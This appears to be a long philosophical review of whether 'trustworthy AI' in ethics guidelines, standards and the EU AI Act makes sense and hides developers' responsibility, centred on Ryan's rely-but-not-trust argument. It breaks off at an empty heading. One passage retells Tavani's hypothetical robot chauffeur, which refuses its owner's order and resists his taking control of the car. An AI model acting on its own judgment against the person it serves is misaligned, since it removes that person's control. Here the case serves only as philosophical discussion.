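# "Trustworthy AI" in ethics guidelines: what the term means and whether it hides developers' responsibility

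## Trust, reliance and responsibility

In ethics guidelines, "trustworthy AI" means artificial intelligence systems that meet a set of legal, ethical and technical standards. The term spread after an expert group advising the European Commission circulated a draft of its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in December 2018 and published the final version in April 2019. Policymakers in the United States and China have since built on it too. Some philosophers object to the term because they think only people, and perhaps organisations, can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", as Freiman (2022) recounts in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*. The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020) develops the objection most thoroughly in *In AI We Trust*, arguing that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and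 that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

That combines a claim about what a word means with a claim about what happens when people use it, and one could accept either without the other. Talk of trusting machines might be confused but harmless, or it might make sense and still be convenient for companies that want to avoid blame. Deciding between these possibilities requires a few distinctions that everyday speech tends to blur.

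### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to plan around the supposition that it will happen, according to Richard Holton, whose account Carolyn McLeod adopts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. On this account, you can rely on a bus while half expecting it to be late, and you need no opinion about anyone's motives. You can even rely on people to behave badly. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a friend who cannot help gossiping, whom you can rely on not to keep a secret.

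Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else. They usually show this with a test from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which began much of the modern debate. People who trust, Baier wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", while people who merely rely can only be disappointed. If a lift sticks between floors and makes you miss a job interview, you may be furious, but it would be odd to think that the lift had wronged you. If you tell a friend about the interview in confidence and the friend tells your boss, it makes sense to resent the friend and ask for an explanation.

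The test shows that we can rely on a person without trusting them. Baier's example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on him as they would on a clock. We can also rely on someone and trust them at the same time. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, relying on the new security guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in profits. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed.

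The test concerns which reaction would be fitting, which may differ from how people actually react. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) allow that we call cars trustworthy and trust a lamp to light. They treat this as a figure of speech, because it would be inappropriate to expect loyalty from the lamp or demand an apology from the car. By the same reasoning, a user who felt betrayed by a chatbot would not show that the chatbot was a proper object of trust. Anyone who thinks it is one has to argue that the feeling was fitting.

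Many later writers have dropped the middle term of Baier's sentence, "let down", and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives everyday counterexamples. A goalkeeper whose defender leaves the near post open, a climber whose partner drops the rope, and a journal editor whose author misses an agreed deadline have all suffered a breach of trust, but none has been betrayed. A breach is a betrayal when the relationship required loyalty, for instance if the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal. This distinction seems right, and it means that critics of "trustworthy AI" must show that a machine cannot let anyone down, in the sense of failing to do what it owed them. That is a stronger claim than that a machine cannot be disloyal, which is easy to accept.

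Trust is usually limited to particular things. Baier describes it as one person (the trustor) entrusting another (the trustee) with something the trustor values, so a patient may trust a doctor with a diagnosis but not with a car. Trust also leaves the trustee some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. Because this discretion exposes the trustor to harm, checking up on someone tends to displace trust. McLeod observes that the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we are trusting them.

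### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the trustor and trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, so either can exist without the other. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes this point in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit and public trust. Investors, many of them professionals, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents in Germany and Britain refused the MMR vaccine for their children because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles. Durán and Pozzi add the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification and whose patients very likely trusted her. People make the opposite error when prejudice about, for example, a speaker's race or gender leads them to disbelieve someone trustworthy.

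We therefore learn little about who deserves trust by measuring how much people trust them. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures measure respondents' attitudes, and inferring trustworthiness from them is like an advertiser claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. O'Neill replies that they "jolly well can". Direct evidence of trustworthiness is harder to get because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, or nobody would trust them.

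A policy can raise trust in AI without making AI more trustworthy, or the reverse. A campaign to increase public trust succeeds if people worry less about AI, whatever the systems are like, whereas a campaign for trustworthy AI succeeds only if the systems, or the people behind them, get better. That improvement might happen without anyone noticing. O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else, rather than to trust more or less overall.

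### Three families of accounts

Ryan sorts accounts of what trust adds to reliance into three groups. Much of the later argument uses this division.

On *rational* accounts, trust is a prediction, based on evidence, that the trustee will do what is expected. The trustee's reasons for doing it do not matter on these accounts.

*Affective* accounts add goodwill. Baier holds that trusting people means depending on their goodwill towards you. In early work, Karen Jones added that the trustor expects the trustee to be directly moved by the thought that someone is counting on them.

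*Normative* accounts of trust concern what the trustee ought to do, as well as what the trustee will do. Katherine Hawley bases the "ought" on commitment. In her view, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. O'Neill's account also belongs in this group, because the practical question in her audit lecture is whether we can believe particular claims and depend on particular commitments.

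In the earlier example, a friend told your boss about the interview. On a rational account of trust, you misjudged how likely the friend was to keep quiet. On an affective account, you learned that the friend cared about you less than you thought. On a normative account, the friend broke a commitment to you.

The main objection to the rational family is that merely predicting what someone will do looks like reliance, not trust. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, notes that you may confidently predict that your worst enemy will take every chance to expose your flaws, but nobody would call that trust except as a metaphor. The objection to goodwill accounts is that relying on someone's goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. We trust strangers without supposing that they are fond of us, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. One can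 stretch "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness and the like, but Jones came to think that this made it a "meaningless catchall" and gave the theory up.

Hawley's account avoids these problems by setting motives aside. If a colleague habitually brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on the colleague but do not trust them, since they never undertook to feed you. If the two of you had planned this together, you could reasonably expect an apology on a day you went hungry. The colleague's motives are irrelevant in both cases. But McLeod reports a case from Andrew Kirton that is difficult even for this view. A sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers kept the commitment, and the sailor felt betrayed.

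Hawley (2020) explains in *How To Be Trustworthy* that trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, and does not require meeting other people's expectations. One way to stay trustworthy is therefore to be careful about what one promises. A developer that promised almost nothing about its product, and delivered that, would have broken no commitment, although a user who had expected much more might feel cheated. Hawley would say that the user had misunderstood the commitment, but also warns that such misunderstandings are common and hard to correct.

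Philosophers have not agreed on which of the three families is right, and Simpson thinks it is a mistake to try to choose between them. On Simpson's view, people have stretched a root notion of trust to fit many different uses, so there are several forms of trust with no single attitude behind them. Paul Faulkner likewise recognises more than one genuine kind of trust. One is predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the trustee will do what they are relied on to do, and another is a richer kind that others can betray. If Simpson and Faulkner are right, the objection that "trustworthy AI" involves only reliance is weaker than it sounds, because the critic would also have to show that readers take the label in the richer sense.

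The familiar fallback, that we should trust the organisations behind AI instead of the machines, also has difficulties. Jones wrote in 1996, "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Jones meant firms and government bodies to count as agents, on a generous reading of what it is to have a will. Hawley doubted this, arguing that the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that this puts the burden of proof on believers in group trust and tries to meet it with an account based on commitments. That approach seems more promising, because a company can make and break commitments whether or not it has feelings.

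### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The charge that the term "trustworthy AI" hides developers' responsibility could mean several things, because people use "responsibility" for at least three relations between a person and a harm.

*Responsibility* here means that someone can properly be praised or blamed for an outcome. *Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to others who can impose consequences. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

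Blame, legal liability and accountability can fall on different parties, as an imaginary accident shows. A lift in an office block drops half a floor and breaks a passenger's ankle. The cause is a cracked brake part that the manufacturer missed despite careful inspection. A maintenance engineer had heard the brake grinding for weeks but passed it on the service sheet anyway. The engineer is to blame. The manufacturer may well have to pay, since many legal systems make producers compensate people injured by a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. The building's owner hired a reputable maintenance firm and did nothing wrong, but still has to hand over the service records and answer the safety inspector's questions, and the inspector can shut the lift down.

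Responsibility, accountability and liability can also change separately afterwards. An insurer can pay what the manufacturer owes, but no contract can transfer the engineer's blame to the insurer. If the owner loses the service records, accountability breaks down and it may be impossible to find out who was responsible, but the manufacturer could still be liable for the cracked part.

Accountability also links responsibility to the earlier contrast between trust and trustworthiness. In O'Neill's account, audits, inspections and professional codes give people a reason to behave well, by finding and punishing bad conduct, and give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. They can fail at either. O'Neill points out that polls show public trust falling over decades of stricter accountability, and suspects that part of the reason, besides actual malpractice, is that institutions publish information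 that non-experts cannot use.

As Freiman states it, the worry about "trustworthy AI" is that people will assign responsibilities to systems that cannot bear them, and that this will weaken the social arrangements for accountability and liability. This worry involves all three relations, and its parts need different evidence. An experiment can show whom readers blame after an accident, but not who would have to pay, which depends on statutes and courts, or whether a regulator could obtain the records.

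An AI system normally involves at least two organisations. The *developer*, which EU law calls the provider, builds the system, and the *deployer* uses it. If a software company builds a program that ranks job applications and a bank uses it to choose whom to interview, the company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had built the program itself, it would be both. The applicants depend on the program, the company and the bank, usually without having chosen any of them, and an applicant whom the program wrongly ranks last may not know which organisation made the mistake.

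## How AI ethics guidelines use the word "trustworthy"

Someone who calls the bank's program for ranking job applicants trustworthy might mean that it ranks them accurately, that the software company built it with care, or that the bank uses it fairly. Guidelines have used the word in all of these senses, often without specifying which. If "trustworthy AI" covers the company and the bank as well as the program, the charge that the term hides developers is mistaken, at least for readers who know how broad the term is.

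### How common the word is

Trust looks like a middling concern when judged by how many guidelines include it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics documents and recorded which principles each one contained. Trust appeared in 28, a third of them, and ranked eighth of the eleven principles. The reviewers saw the documents converging on five others, each included in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

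The method may understate how much the documents' writers cared about trust. Jobin and colleagues counted a document towards transparency if it mentioned related words such as disclosure, explanation or communication, but towards trust only if it used that word. They also stopped searching on 23 April 2019, about two weeks after the expert group published the EU Guidelines, so their collection includes the Guidelines but can contain hardly anything written in response.

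*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and reports a much higher figure, 78%. But that figure is for a merged category, "Reliability/Safety/Security/Trustworthiness", which would include a guideline that asked only for secure software, so we cannot tell how many of the 200 documents used the word "trustworthy". The reviewers treat trustworthiness as part of this category, which they describe as the idea that people should be able to verify that AI is safe and robust, which then promotes users' trust and acceptance. Trustworthiness in this sense is close to what philosophers call reliability, and trust is an effect it has on users. Private companies mentioned this category more than any other, in 87.5% of their documents, while governments most often asked for transparency and civil-society organisations for fairness.

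Responsibility was more than twice as common as trust in the 84 documents, but they rarely defined it and differed on who bears it. Some named developers or designers, and others named institutions or the whole industry. They also differed on whether AI should be held accountable as people are, or whether humans must always bear ultimate responsibility. Corrêa and colleagues found the same split. Most of the documents in their review make developers responsible for their projects, but some extend this to users and even to algorithms "themselves". Their example is *The Ethics of Code*, from the business-software company Sage. They also observe that guidelines from the Finnish company Tieto, which promise systems that can explain themselves, give those systems part of the duty to explain. Both examples come from wording about accountability and explanation, so guidelines can move responsibility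 towards a machine without using the word "trustworthy".

The guidelines also differ on whether trust in AI is worth promoting. Several, especially those from companies, recommend education and awareness campaigns to build it. According to Jobin and colleagues, a smaller number warn that trust may reduce scrutiny of AI and weaken the obligations its producers owe to society. Some guidelines therefore raised Ryan's worry about responsibility before he published his argument in 2020.

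### The word in standards and law

The term is prominent more because of the institutions that adopted it than because of the number of guidelines that use it. In May 2019 the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and they kept the phrase when they revised the principles in 2024. In the preamble they describe trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread and adoption of AI. The accountability principle makes "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play a part in a system's life cycle, answerable for the system's proper functioning according to their roles.

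In the United States, presidents of both parties have used the word "trustworthy" in executive orders on AI. Donald Trump's order of December 2020 promoted trustworthy AI in the federal government. Its principles require federal agencies, for example, to define human roles clearly and to be accountable for the safeguards on the AI they use. Joe Biden's broader order of October 2023 had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept his own, and in July 2025 he cited his 2020 order as a basis for new rules on the language models that agencies buy.

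The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. On its list, trustworthy AI systems are:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

"Accountable" is out of place on a list of system characteristics, since nobody can fine or dismiss a program. NIST's accompanying text ties the characteristics to the decisions of the people who build and oversee a system, so NIST does not seem to have meant that the system itself is accountable. A reader who sees only the list could easily miss this.

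Standards bodies have gone furthest in applying the word to things other than people. In a 2022 vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and applies it to products and data as well as organisations, so a bridge could be trustworthy. This definition also conflicts with Hawley's view, since a developer that kept its few promises but disappointed its users' higher expectations would be trustworthy by Hawley's standard but not by ISO's.

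The word also appears in binding law. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. The Act defines dozens of terms, but not "trustworthy". *The epistemologies of trust*, an April 2026 paper from George Washington University, says that global policy has settled on the term without widespread agreement on what it means.

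### What the EU Guidelines call trustworthy

The EU Guidelines discuss the term in the most detail. According to the European Commission's web page on them, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful (complying with applicable laws), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and socially. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group included robustness because AI can do harm even when everyone involved means well.

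In the Guidelines, the expert group derives four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It draws seven requirements from these principles and turns the requirements into a list of questions for practitioners. The table applies the seven requirements to the job-ranking program.

| Requirement | What it asks for | In the job-ranking example |
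|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and oversee the system | A recruiter can overrule the ranking |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan | The same application gets the same rank twice |
| Privacy and data governance | Organisations protect personal data and control its quality and use | Only recruiters can open applicants' files |
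| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with AI | Applicants learn that a program ranked them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone | Women with the same record as men get the same rank |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits everyone, including future generations | The company considers how much energy the program uses |
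| Accountability | Audits are possible, and people harmed by the system can get redress | A wrongly rejected applicant gets a new hearing |

Sources differ on who or what has to meet these requirements. The European Commission presents them as requirements that "AI systems should meet in order to be deemed trustworthy". Smuha applies the same three components to "the actors and processes involved in AI systems", which should be lawful, ethical and robust. The expert group includes both in its introduction to the Guidelines, writing that trustworthy AI concerns the system itself and also "all actors and processes" in its social and technical setting, throughout its life.

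The group compares this to trust in aviation, nuclear power and food safety. The comparison is apt because people who trust air travel have confidence in the plane and also depend on the airline's mechanics, the pilots' training and the inspectors who can ground a plane.

In its glossary, the expert group follows earlier research in defining trust as either beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. The group comes close to conceding the critics' main point when it acknowledges that trust is "usually not a property ascribed to machines". Its stated aim is that people should be able to trust that AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust, and to trust the people and processes behind them.

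Ryan could accept most of this, because one can trust *that* a lift's brakes work without trusting them as one trusts a friend. The glossary blurs the distinction between trust and trustworthiness, but the group fairly clearly meant "trustworthy AI" as shorthand for a claim about systems together with the organisations around them. Most of the philosophical problems come from this shorthand.

The passages on accountability also mix vague summary with more definite detail. According to the Commission's summary, "mechanisms should be put in place" to ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes. This wording implies that somebody is responsible for a system, but doesn't specify who has to set up the mechanisms.

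In the full document, the expert group breaks accountability into auditability, reporting and reducing negative impacts, handling trade-offs, and redress. It expects developers to apply the seven requirements in design and deployers to ensure the systems they use meet them, while end-users should be able to ask for both. Anyone who decides a trade-off between requirements has to answer for that decision. The whole document addresses "AI practitioners", which, Smuha reports, means individuals or organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, other than as end-users or consumers.

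The Guidelines largely omit liability. The expert group names lawfulness as a component of trustworthy AI but then sets it aside, assuming that existing legal duties continue to apply. The Guidelines do not specify, for example, whether the software company or the bank must compensate a wrongly rejected applicant.

Compliance with the Guidelines is also voluntary. Smuha writes that the group wanted to provide practical tools partly to keep compliance from becoming an empty public-relations exercise. After a trial that ended in December 2019, the group published the final list of questions in July 2020 as a self-assessment for developers and deployers. The list helps an organisation that wants to find its own mistakes, but the answers are weaker evidence for outsiders because they come from the organisation that would benefit from a good result.

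The full text of the EU Guidelines therefore keeps developers and deployers visible. Critics who say it hides them would have a stronger case if they argued that most people see only the label or a short summary, and that these leave the organisations out. Whether people read the label as leaving them out is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the text of the Guidelines.

### How other guidelines use it

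Guidelines elsewhere are often less careful. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined roughly 100 distinct documents, taken from five earlier surveys with some newer documents added. She asked who is supposed to trust whom, why, and what would make an AI system worthy of trust. She mostly reports her results in words such as "rarely" and "most", so they show patterns better than exact proportions. The collection also leans towards English-language documents.

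Most of the guidelines treat trust as a means to something else and aim to build, foster, increase or maintain it. Only a few warn against trusting too much. Reinhardt's example is an Australian government framework that lists what AI could do for the economy, society and the environment, then says that citizens will need to trust AI applications to get these benefits. On this view, distrust is an obstacle to adoption. The guidelines pay little attention to the possibility that some people distrust a system because it deserves distrust.

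Guidelines differ on who should trust whom or what. Some concern the public's trust, while those from companies and business associations tend to emphasise the trust of customers and users. Health guidelines sometimes mention clinicians. The trusted party can be a technology, an institution or a person. Under the Asilomar AI Principles, published by the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, AI researchers and developers should trust one another. Reinhardt objects that guidelines lump together trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology, although each may require something different. A bank that wants its recruiters to trust the ranking program can show them the program's error rate, but rejected applicants may care more about whether the bank will listen to them.

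Reinhardt also found that the guidelines share no single principle that makes AI trustworthy. Transparency comes up often, but so do reliability, safety, fairness, privacy, accountability, human oversight and many others. One document includes women's economic empowerment, and one on health care includes the system's success rate. IBM justifies its demand for explanations by saying that "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning", which applies to software a standard people usually apply to each other. Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthy" is turning into an umbrella term for everything good, and compares "trustworthy AI" to a mythical land of plenty where everything is available at once.

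This creates a practical problem because the principles can conflict. If the bank explained each applicant's ranking by comparing them with other applicants, it would reveal information about those others. A guideline that includes both transparency and privacy without prioritizing either lets the bank choose the easier one and still call the program trustworthy. Reinhardt suggests shortening the list of principles, ranking them, or reconsidering whether "trustworthy" suits AI at all.

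She finds that guidelines rarely treat who developed a system as a reason to trust or distrust it, and this is her most relevant finding for Ryan's charge. The main exception she gives is a report on AI in health care that lists "who developed it?" among the questions to ask. The guidelines also contain little about who paid for a system or the conditions under which people worked on it.

Responsibility appears in 60 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, but they cite only three that call for trustworthy developers or organisations. Guidelines often make developers responsible but seldom suggest that trust should depend on what those developers are like. This is a gap, especially on a commitment-based account like Hawley's, where a company's record of keeping its promises is some of the best evidence of its trustworthiness. The gap supports a narrower complaint than Ryan's.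 The guidelines direct attention to the product's features and away from its maker's record, but that does not relieve the maker of blame.

Reinhardt adds that many guidelines assume people will trust AI if it is trustworthy. People may refuse to use a system that meets every requirement, so developers who follow the guidelines to gain users could be disappointed. She suspects that people may need institutionalised distrust, such as binding standards and mandatory audits, more than additional trust.

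### Agreement on words, disagreement on meaning

A later paper, *Trust Issues* (Autumn Toney-Wails and colleagues, 2024), found more agreement. It compared the language of government policies with that of research papers and found that both relied on six concepts: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. However, the two groups used particular terms at different rates, which suggests that governments and researchers have different priorities.

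Researchers also disagree about what makes AI trustworthy. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. They found 241 papers that contained the word "trustworthiness", but judged that only 43 contributed to an understanding of it. Among those 43, some authors based trustworthiness on transparency, and others on demonstrated reliability, even if nobody could see how the system worked. Others based it on audits, ethics, or the institutions around the system.

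Transparency was again the most common theme, appearing in 21 of the 43 papers. Safety and reliability each appeared in only three, which is surprising because Corrêa and colleagues, in their review of guidelines, considered trustworthiness so close to safety and reliability that they counted the three together. The conference papers also discussed organisations more than Reinhardt's guidelines did, with 12 linking trustworthiness to the institutions that develop AI. The two collections differ too much for a strict comparison, but the difference suggests that the meaning of "trustworthy" doesn't prevent people from applying it to developers.

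Mehrotra and colleagues also found researchers confusing trust with trustworthiness when measuring them. Some asked users how much they trusted a system, or observed how often users followed its advice, while others scored its technical performance. In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate their measures or results. The reviewers point out that companies have little reason to help with this, because a provider whose users are overconfident in its product would have to publicise the product's weaknesses to correct them, and could lose sales.

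The George Washington University paper suggests why the disagreement persists. Drawing on a discussion among heads of the university's interdisciplinary institutes, it identifies four worldviews. In the technocratic view, trust is a matter of measurement. In the relational view, it depends on agency and a social contract. The critical view sets trust against power, and the pragmatic view focuses on everyday checking. The paper calls trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups can work with while each understands it differently. It argues that more technical work will not produce a single definition, because the groups disagree about what kind of thing trust is.

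A discussion at one university cannot show how common these worldviews are, but the idea fits the history of the term. A standards engineer can approve of "trustworthy AI" as a set of test results, and a civil-rights lawyer can approve of it as a demand on powerful companies. They can sign the same document and not discover that they wanted different things until someone has to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

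### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

EU lawmakers had to make that kind of decision when they wrote the AI Act, and they based it on risk. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, recall the seven requirements of the EU Guidelines as non-binding principles. They explain six of them but only name the seventh, accountability. The binding articles ban a few uses of AI, attach conditions to those they classify as high-risk, and leave most others with few duties or none. For a high-risk system, the risk that remains after precautions must be "judged to be acceptable".

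Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, object to this approach in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, first published in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. They argue that the Act's drafters conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, and that the EU relied on a simplistic idea of trust and oversold what its regulation could achieve.

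Everyday cases support the distinction between acceptable risk and trustworthiness. You might accept the risk of buying a used car from a dealer you consider dishonest, because the price is low and a mechanic has looked at the engine. You might also refuse a very dangerous operation even from a surgeon who deserves your complete trust. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, what one gets in return, and who bears it, while trustworthiness depends on things like competence, honesty and commitment.

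The difference is especially important when one party judges the risk and another bears it. Suppose the job-ranking program wrongly rejects two good applicants in every hundred, and the company and the bank judge this acceptable in exchange for faster hiring. The rejected applicants never agreed to that exchange. They also can't tell from this judgement whether the bank would admit a mistake or correct it, which they would need to know before trusting the bank.

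Legislators have good reason to regulate risk, as the Act does, because they need standards that courts and inspectors can apply, and acceptable risk is easier to assess than a company's character. But that does not make "trustworthy" the right name for the systems that pass. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed earlier research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and concluded that it was uncertain whether the EU could create trust among citizens in this way. They also warned that how much people trust AI might not match how trustworthy it is. People may trust a system more than they should if they take legal approval as a sign that it deserves their trust, when approval shows only that someone found the risks tolerable.

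## Ryan's argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt worry that people will trust AI systems more than they should. Ryan thinks that any trust in an AI system is a mistake, however well the system works, because AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust. He does not number the steps of his argument, but they come to this:

1. Something can be trustworthy only if it is the kind of thing people can trust.
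2. To trust someone to do something is to have confidence that they will do it, to believe they are competent, to be vulnerable to what they do, to be open to betrayal, and to expect them to act from goodwill or from a commitment to the relationship.
3. AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability.
4. AI cannot betray anyone, because only full moral agents can.
5. AI cannot act from goodwill, because it feels nothing.
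6. AI cannot have a moral commitment to anyone, because it is not a fit subject of blame.
7. Rational accounts of trust, which require neither possible betrayal nor any particular motive, describe reliance instead of trust.

Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, so AI cannot be trustworthy. He also claims that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers disown their responsibility, but his conclusion does not depend on this claim.

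The phrase "can trust" in the first premise is ambiguous. Ryan accepts that people can take a trusting attitude towards a machine, but he means that this attitude is never appropriate. He calls it "misplaced trust", a phrase he takes from O'Neill. O'Neill applies it to people who trust deceivers, and a deceiver could have been honest. Trusting a lift is a different sort of mistake, because on this view no improvement could make the lift trustworthy. A lift could not be untrustworthy either, and Ryan says we should not distrust AI merely because we cannot trust it. Critics of a biased program would therefore have to call it unreliable, or call its maker untrustworthy.

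Ryan gives two versions of the definition in premise 2. In the introduction, he says the trustor must believe that the trustee has affective or normative reasons for acting. When he later lists the components in full, he adds a third option, that the trustee's motivation does not matter, which allows rational accounts as well. The first version excludes rational accounts before he has argued against them. Under the second, AI qualifies for one kind of trust, so he needs a separate argument that this kind is not really trust. He offers one, so the fairest reading is that his case depends mainly on premise 7.

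### What Ryan takes the EU Guidelines to claim

Ryan presents his argument as a reply to the EU expert group. He reads the group as proposing three things to trust: the technology, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical systems around it. He does not object to the last two but calls the proposal to trust the technology "far more radical".

This is partly fair, because the group did write that trustworthy AI concerns the system itself. Ryan therefore did not misrepresent its view when he inserted "including the AI technology itself" into a quotation about "all actors and processes". He is less fair to the glossary. He reports that the group wants to ascribe trustworthiness to AI even though it is not typically a property of machines, but the glossary's stated aim is trust *that* systems are lawful, ethical and robust. This kind of trust is a belief about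 the systems, which is not the attitude Ryan objects to.

Ryan also draws on the Guidelines to argue that companies must answer for their products. He quotes the group's demand for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability, and cites its pages on what governments, industry leaders, research institutions and practitioners should do. His complaint is therefore about the label "trustworthy AI" and the claim that the technology can be trusted. One could accept that complaint and still think the Guidelines give developers the right duties.

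### Confidence, competence and vulnerability

The table shows which components each family of accounts requires, and Ryan's verdict on AI.

| Component | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the trustee will act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the trustee is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability to the trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
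| Possible betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motivation | Any | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | Only if any motive will do |

To illustrate confidence, Ryan imagines a friend who promises to climb Mount Everest with him but always sets ludicrous goals and never follows through. Ryan might hope that this friend will turn up, but he cannot trust him to. People can have confidence in a machine, for instance when they get into a self-driving car. Many people lack confidence in AI. In a 2018 Pew survey of 979 technology experts, business leaders and activists, 37% thought that AI would not leave people better off. But people probably lacked confidence in trains and telephones at first too, and Ryan's argument requires only that confidence in AI be possible.

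Confidence may not be necessary for trust even between people. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McLeod discusses "therapeutic trust", as when parents lend teenagers the family car, believing that they may well abuse the trust but hoping to make them more responsible. Ryan himself says that someone might trust a partner who has cheated before, with little confidence in them. He treats the components of trust as matters of degree and says that trust must contain "many" of them. AI has three of the five, so he has to explain why the missing two are essential. Therapeutic trust doesn't support the case for trusting AI, though, since it makes sense only if the trustee might respond to being trusted.

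Competence is specific to a task. The friend in the Everest example may have the moral competence to keep a promise but still be unfit for the climb. Ryan sees most gaps in AI's competence as engineering problems that developers can fix, as they did with the weak chess programs of the early 1990s, but he makes an exception for moral competence. His concession therefore covers tasks such as driving or predicting tumours, but not those that require moral judgement, such as deciding when to break a confidence.

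Ryan says we are vulnerable to AI because self-driving cars can injure us, robots in health care can affect us emotionally, and the AI that banks and insurers use can cost us money. He adds that people who never chose to use AI are vulnerable to it too. But he also says that trust involves accepting vulnerability, which these people may not have done. A recruiter who chooses to depend on the bank's job-ranking program could meet this condition, but most of the applicants could not, because they had no say in whether the bank used it.

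### Betrayal

Ryan says that a computer that will not turn on, a lift that is out of order, or a dog that tears up the couch can at most leave us "justly" disappointed. The word "justly" matters because his condition is whether the trustor "may feel betrayed", and people can feel betrayed when the feeling is not fitting.

Ryan's main example involving AI comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital urgently, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control of the car. Tavani feels let down, but he decides that he may have trusted the robot more than it warranted, and that accusing it of betrayal would be unfair because its programming left it unable to do anything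 else. Ryan agrees, and concludes that only full moral agents can betray.

The example only weakly supports that conclusion. A human chauffeur who refused to run a red light would not have betrayed Tavani either, so the example does not show a difference between people and robots. Ryan also leaves out the middle term of Baier's contrast, being let down, which is how Tavani first felt. To show that the robot did not let Tavani down in this sense, Ryan has to show that it owed him nothing, and that depends on whether a machine can have obligations at all.

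Rigid programming is also probably not the right explanation. Ryan notes later in the paper that AI systems often surprise their creators, which doesn't fit the idea of a robot carrying out fixed instructions. He could reply that surprising behaviour need not be free, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable but doesn't choose where the ball lands. That seems right, but then he has to argue directly that AI is not a moral agent, which he does when he discusses the trustee's motivation.

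### Goodwill

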